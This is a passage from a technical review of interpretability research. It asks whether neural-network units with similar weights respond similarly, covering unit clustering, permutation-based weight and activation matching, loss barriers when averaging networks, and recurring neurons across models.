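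Their summary does not mention an exception, the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Sets from the correlation graph had effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38 on the optimised images, or roughly twice the activation of random sets, while sets from the weight graph were at or below the random level. In that network, connections poorly predicted which units a single image can activate together.

Some tests with high Fisher statistics also had effect measures below 1, such as the accuracy test for ResNet-18. In these tests, a few sets were unusually important, but the typical set mattered less than a random one. Two further tests measured whether sets specialise in particular classes, one using the drop in accuracy for each class and the other using the network's predictions for the optimised images. Neither showed much specialisation, and by the first measure the sets were often less specialised than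 random ones.

This supports the claim that units with the same strong connections tend to have somewhat related functions, at least in some large networks. That claim is looser than the usual assumption. The tests concern whole sets of units, so they don't show whether the two closest filters in a set are activated by similar images.

Network designers can also group filters in advance, as in the branches of InceptionV1. A filter's branch only partly indicates its function, since Gorton found no feature that lay entirely on the curve detectors' branch. Filters in different branches also differ in size, so one must pad the smaller ones with zeros before computing their cosine similarity.

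### What drives a unit and what the unit drives

In Hod and colleagues' two main tests, the optimised images depend on what activates the units, while the drop in accuracy also depends on what later layers do with the units' outputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) studied this difference directly in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They call a similarity measure "upstream" if it compares how two units respond to inputs, and "downstream" if it compares how the units affect the network's output.

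One of Lange and colleagues' upstream measures is the covariance of two units' activations, and the other compares the units' gradients with respect to the pixels. The two downstream measures compare how the units affect the network's final outputs and its error. Each of these four measures has a version with normalisation and one without, making eight in total. Lange and colleagues clustered a layer's units using each measure, then checked whether different measures grouped the same units together.

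Clusters from different upstream measures were similar, as were those from different downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Training reduced this gap only slightly. Two units that respond to similar images can therefore play different roles in the network's decision, like the units for buttons and keys that Achtibat and colleagues examined. All 249 trained networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and classified handwritten digits. The amount of disagreement may well differ in large convolutional networks.

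None of the eight measures is a plain weight similarity, but one comes close in the first hidden layer. With ReLU, a unit's gradient with respect to the pixels is its weight vector $w_i$ when the unit is active and zero otherwise. The normalised gradient measure is then

$$|\cos(w_i,w_j)|\;\frac{p_{ij}}{\sqrt{p_i\,p_j}}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the fractions of images that activate each unit, and $p_{ij}$ is the fraction that activate both. Clusters based on this measure agreed fairly well with clusters based on covariance, and this agreement appeared only after training. In networks with random weights it was largely missing. That is modest support for the idea that training brings weights and responses into line. It is modest because Lange and colleagues averaged over both hidden layers, and because $p_{ij}$ already contains information about responses.

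Results on dropout, however, hint that units can become more alike in their responses without becoming more alike in their weights. Lange and colleagues found that dropout made the clusters much more distinct, which they attribute to units' responses becoming nearly identical. RoyChowdhury and colleagues, also using fully connected networks, found slightly fewer near-duplicate weight vectors with dropout. In a first layer of 1,000 units, the number of groups at a cosine of 0.9 rose from 356 without dropout to 384 at the highest dropout rate. The two studies used different data sets and measures, so this comparison is tentative.

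## Tests across networks: matching units by weights and by activations

Another test is to train the same architecture twice, from different random starting weights. Each unit in the first network may have a counterpart in the second. Researchers can look for it by comparing filters or by comparing responses, then check whether both methods give the same pairs.

### Why the channels need reordering

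Past the first layer, filters from two separately trained networks cannot be compared directly, because the units of a hidden layer have no fixed order. Suppose the first layer of one network has a horizontal-edge detector, a vertical-edge detector and a colour detector, in that order, and the first layer of another has the same three units but with the colour detector first. A second-layer unit with weights $(3, 1, 0)$ in the first network then responds identically to every image as a unit with weights $(0, 3, 1)$ in the second, although the cosine between their weights is 0.3.

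Neural networks have permutation symmetry, which means that if two units in a hidden layer swap places, and the weights applied to them in the next layer swap too, the network's output stays the same. A layer of $d$ units has $d!$ possible orders, and these counts multiply across layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent arrangements at about $10^{35{,}160}$ for VGG-16 and $10^{55{,}109}$ for ResNet-50, not counting rescaled channels. Each network ends up with one of these arrangements by chance. The weights of first-layer filters can still be compared directly across networks, because every network receives the colour channels of an image in the same order.

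### Pairing units by their responses

Responses do not depend on the order of the channels, so units in two networks can be correlated directly by showing both networks the same images. Li, Yosinski and colleagues did this in *Convergent Learning* with four AlexNet-type networks trained on ImageNet, whose accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They correlated the responses of every unit in a layer of one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another, over the validation images and the positions within them.

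They paired the units in two ways. The first method matched each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units shared that partner. The second used each partner only once and maximised the sum of the correlations. The two methods mostly gave the same pairs for units that had a good partner. The table shows how many units had no good partner.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
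|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

At a correlation of 0.5, one unit's activation accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's, so most units in the deeper layers had no close counterpart. But the best pairs matched almost perfectly, and the patches that activated them most looked alike. Results were similar with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations.

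Some units that match no single unit in the other network do match a combination of several. Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that favours using few of them. An average of 4.7 units was enough in the first layer, with a moderate loss of accuracy, and 2.5 in the second, with almost no loss. In the three deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. They suggest that two networks may divide up the same information differently. For example, if one network has six units for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one pairing has to match the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

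This method doesn't use weights, but it sets an upper limit on how similarly units matched by weights can respond. If a unit's best partner by response has a correlation below 0.5, a partner chosen by its filter cannot have a higher correlation than that best partner.

### Activation matching and weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to merge separately trained networks by averaging their weights, which makes sense only if corresponding units are in the same order. Two of their methods find that order, one by comparing the units' weights and the other by comparing their activations.

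Activation matching compares responses to the training images. Let $a_i$ be the list of activations of unit $i$ in network A, and $b_k$ the list for unit $k$ in the same layer of network B. A pairing $\sigma$ assigns a different unit $\sigma(i)$ of B to each unit $i$ of A. The best pairing has the smallest total squared difference, which expands to

$$\sum_i \|a_i - b_{\sigma(i)}\|^2 = \sum_i \|a_i\|^2 + \sum_k \|b_k\|^2 - 2\sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\sigma(i)}$$

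The first two sums are the same for every pairing, so the task is to maximise the sum of the dot products $a_i \cdot b_{\sigma(i)}$. This is a linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly, and each layer can be solved separately. The dot product gives strongly active units more influence than a correlation would, but Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well.

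Weight matching needs no images. Let $W^A_{\ell,ij}$ be the kernel with which unit $i$ in layer $\ell$ of network A reads channel $j$. The method looks for the pairings, one for each hidden layer, that maximise

$$\sum_\ell \sum_{i,j} W^A_{\ell,ij} \cdot W^B_{\ell,\,\sigma_\ell(i)\,\sigma_{\ell-1}(j)}$$

Weight matching takes the dot product of each unit's filter with its partner's filter, after reordering the partner's input channels to match. Maximising the sum of these dot products is equivalent to minimising the Euclidean distance between the two networks' full weight vectors.

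The layers no longer have separate problems, because a new pairing in one layer reorders the input channels of the next. Finding the best solution is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore use an approximate procedure:

1. Pair the units in the order in which the two networks happen to list them.
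2. Pick a layer, keep the pairings of all other layers fixed, and compute a score for every possible pair of units in it.
3. Solve the linear assignment problem for these scores.
4. Repeat this for all layers in random order until no pairing changes.

The score in step 2 is the sum of two dot products. One compares the two units' filters, and the other compares their outgoing weights, which are the kernels the next layer applies to their outputs. Weight matching can therefore pair two units with different filters because their outgoing weights are similar. The procedure takes seconds to minutes, but it can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

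### Averaging the matched networks

To test a pairing, one reorders network B accordingly and mixes its weights with those of A. The loss $L$ is a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are, and the loss barrier is the highest loss along the straight path between the two networks, compared with the average at its ends:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\,\Theta_A + \lambda\,\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

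Here $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the complete lists of weights. The peak is usually near the midpoint, where both networks' weights count equally. If every unit had an identical partner, all mixtures would be the same network and the barrier would be zero. Without reordering, the average of two trained networks usually performs badly because it blends unrelated filters.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet20 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. After weight matching, the barrier was clearly above zero at standard width and shrank as the layers got wider, until it vanished for wide ResNet20 networks. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67% compared with no reordering. A remaining barrier does not prove that no suitable pairing exists, because nobody can check every pairing.

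In another experiment, they trained two ResNet20 networks on different parts of CIFAR-100. They trained one network on 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the remaining 50, and the second network on the rest. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy.

A low barrier does not require partners to be nearly identical. Suppose two filters read the same inputs, and their responses have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$. Before ReLU, the average of the two filters then has a correlation of

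$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

with each original. For $\rho = 0.5$ this is 0.87, and even for unrelated units it is 0.71. The averaged responses are weaker by the same factor, and ten layers with a factor of 0.87 would leave less than a quarter of the original strength. This explains why Bökman and Kahl restored each channel's typical strength when they averaged networks with their mirror images. If the network compensates for the weaker signal, it may tolerate an average of units that are only moderately alike.

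### Where weight matching falls behind

Ainsworth and colleagues report that weight matching and activation matching perform similarly, which they found remarkable because weight matching uses no data. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) found that the two methods do perform similarly on wide, fully trained networks, but that activation matching usually does better across a broader range of conditions.

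The main experiments used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with layer normalisation (a relative of batch normalisation that treats each image separately). Two trained networks had an error barrier of about 70 percentage points. Applying a pairing computed from the final weights to earlier stages of the same two training runs left a barrier of only 3 to 8 points at every stage. However, weight matching on the earlier weights failed to find a suitable pairing until about 80 passes through the training data.

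So the units already had compatible partners early in training, but matching by weights could not yet find them. One likely reason is that the random starting weights still obscured the changes made by training. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching relies on large weights, which appear later in training. Deleting the smallest weights before matching made no difference, but deleting weights at random made the pairings worse. Weight matching also succeeded earlier in training for layers near the input than for deeper ones.

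Pruning caused similar problems for weight matching. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the weights and retrained. Matching the resulting sparse networks by their weights left high barriers between them, although the pairing from the original dense networks still worked.

The pruning experiments are also some of the best evidence that partners use their inputs in similar ways. Sharma and colleagues recorded which weights survived in network A, reordered this pattern to fit network B, applied it to B at an early stage of training and retrained B. With about 7% of its weights, B reached the accuracy of the dense network. Without the reordering, the same pattern failed at every level of sparsity, even though it kept as many weights in each layer. The channels and positions that matter for a unit therefore also matter, to some extent, for its partner. But retraining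 changed B's surviving weights, so their values could still have differed from A's.

A test with three networks, A, B and C, casts doubt on the idea that each unit has one true counterpart in another network. If each unit had one, matching A to C and B to C would also match A to B correctly. In VGG-16 and ResNet20, matching A and B through C left much higher barriers between them than matching them directly, although the barriers fell as the networks got wider. Crisostomi (2026) points out in *Model Merging* that methods that match two networks at a time do not guarantee consistent pairings across three or more. The inconsistency could mean that some units have several equally good partners or none, or that errors in the two matches add up.

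### Low barriers between dissimilar filters

In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) measured how much closer matching brings the weights of two networks. The reduction in distance gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the matched weights. If the two weight vectors have equal norms and are perpendicular before matching, then matching that raises their cosine to $c$ multiplies the distance between them by $\sqrt{1-c}$.

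| Network and images | Reduction in distance | Cosine this implies | Barrier at the midpoint | Barrier predicted from closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 7.52 |
| Fully connected, clothing | 17.9% | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| Fully connected, digits | 20.3% | 0.36 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

In the two convolutional networks, a filter and its partner thus have an average cosine of only about 0.13, where filters with larger norms count more. Even random networks would have an average slightly above zero, because the search picks the best of very many pairings. Weight matching maximises the total dot product, so another pairing could have a much higher average only if the search had failed badly. Some pairs may be close, especially in the first layer, but the typical filter has no near-duplicate in the other network.

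The last column of the table gives the barrier that Ito and colleagues estimated from the slope and curvature of the loss around each network. This approximation works if the two networks are close together. For the convolutional networks, the estimate was far too high. With the usual cross-entropy loss, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. So the closeness of the weights cannot explain why the averaged networks work.

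Ito and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the singular value decomposition. It writes a layer's weights as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

where each part detects one pattern $v_i$ across the input channels and passes it on as a pattern $u_i$ across the layer's units, with strength $s_i$. In hidden layers, separately trained networks had nearly the same strengths but different patterns. A matched pair of patterns contributes to the weight-matching objective in proportion to the product of its two strengths, so the search mainly aligns the strongest parts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the alignment of these parts rose from about 0 to at most about 0.2 in VGG11 and ResNet20.

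That modest alignment can still matter a lot, because the inputs to a hidden layer lie mostly along the strongest patterns. As the covariance formula implies, the rest of the weights can then differ with little effect on the responses.

Ito and colleagues found that activation matching gave similar barriers and alignment to weight matching, and they conclude that both methods succeed for the same reason. These results do not show that both methods pair the same units. Pairings with very different weight similarities can produce nearly equal barriers, as a third method from *Git Re-Basin* shows. This method searches directly for the pairing that gives the averaged network a low loss. In Ito and colleagues' version, it achieved a barrier of 0.06 for VGG11, while the distance between the networks stayed at about 800 and the strongest parts remained almost unaligned, at 0.04.

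Testing whether weight matching and activation matching agree requires counting the units in each layer that get the same partner from both. Barriers and alignment scores don't provide this count. Two random pairings agree on an average of one unit per layer, whatever the layer's width, so chance agreement in a layer of 256 units is about 0.4%. Repeating weight matching with the layers visited in different orders would show how much disagreement comes from the search itself. A high count among units with strongly correlated partners would be good evidence that units with similar filters in different networks also respond similarly. The evidence would be cleaner still if weight matching left out the outgoing weights.

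### Layers that agree without matching units

Two layers can also be similar as a whole when their individual units are not. Guth and Ménard (*On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, 2024) compared whole layers across networks. They used a simplified VGG network in which each layer applies ten fixed spatial kernels to every channel and learns only how to mix the results. The kernels were five shapes and their negatives, which summarise the spatial patterns they had found in ordinary VGG networks. Those patterns were much the same across kernel sizes, image collections and layers after the first.

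Instead of pairing units, they look for a rotation $A$ that turns the activations $\phi(x)$ of one network's layer into the activations $\phi'(x)$ of the other's as closely as possible. A unit in the next layer with weights $w$ then corresponds to one with weights $w' = Aw$, because

$$w' \cdot \phi'(x) \approx Aw \cdot A\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Unlike a permutation, which can only reorder channels, a rotation can blend them. The rotation is computed from responses, so the comparison does not use weights alone. Rotating a network's channels also does not produce an equivalent network, because ReLU commutes only with reordering and positive rescaling.

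After this alignment, Guth and Ménard compare the covariance of the weights in each layer. This covariance describes how the weights on different channels vary together across the layer's units, while the input covariance describes the data. Two layers can have the same weight covariance without having any units in common. For example, suppose one layer has the filters $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the other has $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. In both layers, each channel's squared weights sum to 1 (up to rounding) and the products of the weights on the two channels sum to zero, so the uncentered covariances are identical. Yet no filter in one layer has a cosine above 0.71 with a filter in the other.

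Two larger layers can have similar statistics without sharing any filters, just as two random samples from one population can have similar statistics without sharing any individuals. The next layer can often compensate for the difference in filters. If the layers were linear, it could compute the same responses from either pair of filters in the example.

Guth and Ménard trained two networks on small ImageNet pictures from different random starting points and found very similar leading patterns of channel weights in them. Networks trained on different image collections also had similar patterns over a range of layers, although the similarity decreased with depth. The similarity between a network trained on the correct labels and one trained on random labels was only about 0.2, where 0 is the value for a randomly rotated copy and 1 is the highest value expected for a layer of that size. Training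 on a given kind of task thus seems to produce a characteristic population of filters, which may explain how two networks can perform similarly even when their individual filters don't match closely.

### Which units recur

Recent theory suggests when training should determine the individual units in a layer and when it should determine only the information the layer contains. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) assumes that images depend on hidden variables, which also determine or reflect the class labels. If a network has at least as many units as there are relevant variables, the best classifier represents those variables up to a linear mixture. The labels do not determine the mixture, so two training runs can produce different ones. A one-to-one pairing of units would then fail even though both layers contain the same information.

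Each unit must represent exactly one hidden variable if, in addition, the variables are non-negative with a particular sparse distribution, the network has exactly as many units as variables, its activations cannot be negative, and training favours low activity. Two training runs then differ only in the order and scale of their units. Zhou and Klindt trained small encoder networks on synthetic data of this kind, and units with ReLU came to represent single variables. Units without ReLU still represented mixtures of variables, as did units trained on variables spread over a sphere. Nobody knows how many hidden variables photographs have, so nobody can check whether a convolutional layer has the right number of units.

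Some units recur across networks and others do not. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no convolutional filters of the kind discussed here. They compared the image models OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio with image-generating diffusion transformers, and also compared several families of language models. They counted two units as a recurring pair, which they call Rosetta Neurons, if each was the other's most correlated counterpart.

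The number of these recurring units grew with model size, roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units would therefore have about three to five times as many recurring units, and their share would fall by half or more. Untrained networks had hardly any. Recurring units also became more selective in larger models, while the others still responded to mixtures of things. Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for units. The most useful features each get their own unit in every model, and the rest share units in ways that differ between models.

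These counts are not comparable with the table for AlexNet, because the best mutual match can still have a low correlation. They are also based only on responses, so they do not show whether recurring units have similar weights. If convolutional networks follow the same pattern, polysemantic units should be the hardest to match, and a wider layer should have more units with counterparts in other networks, but these units should make up a smaller share of the layer. The vanishing barriers in wide ResNet20 networks would then not mean that nearly every unit has a counterpart.
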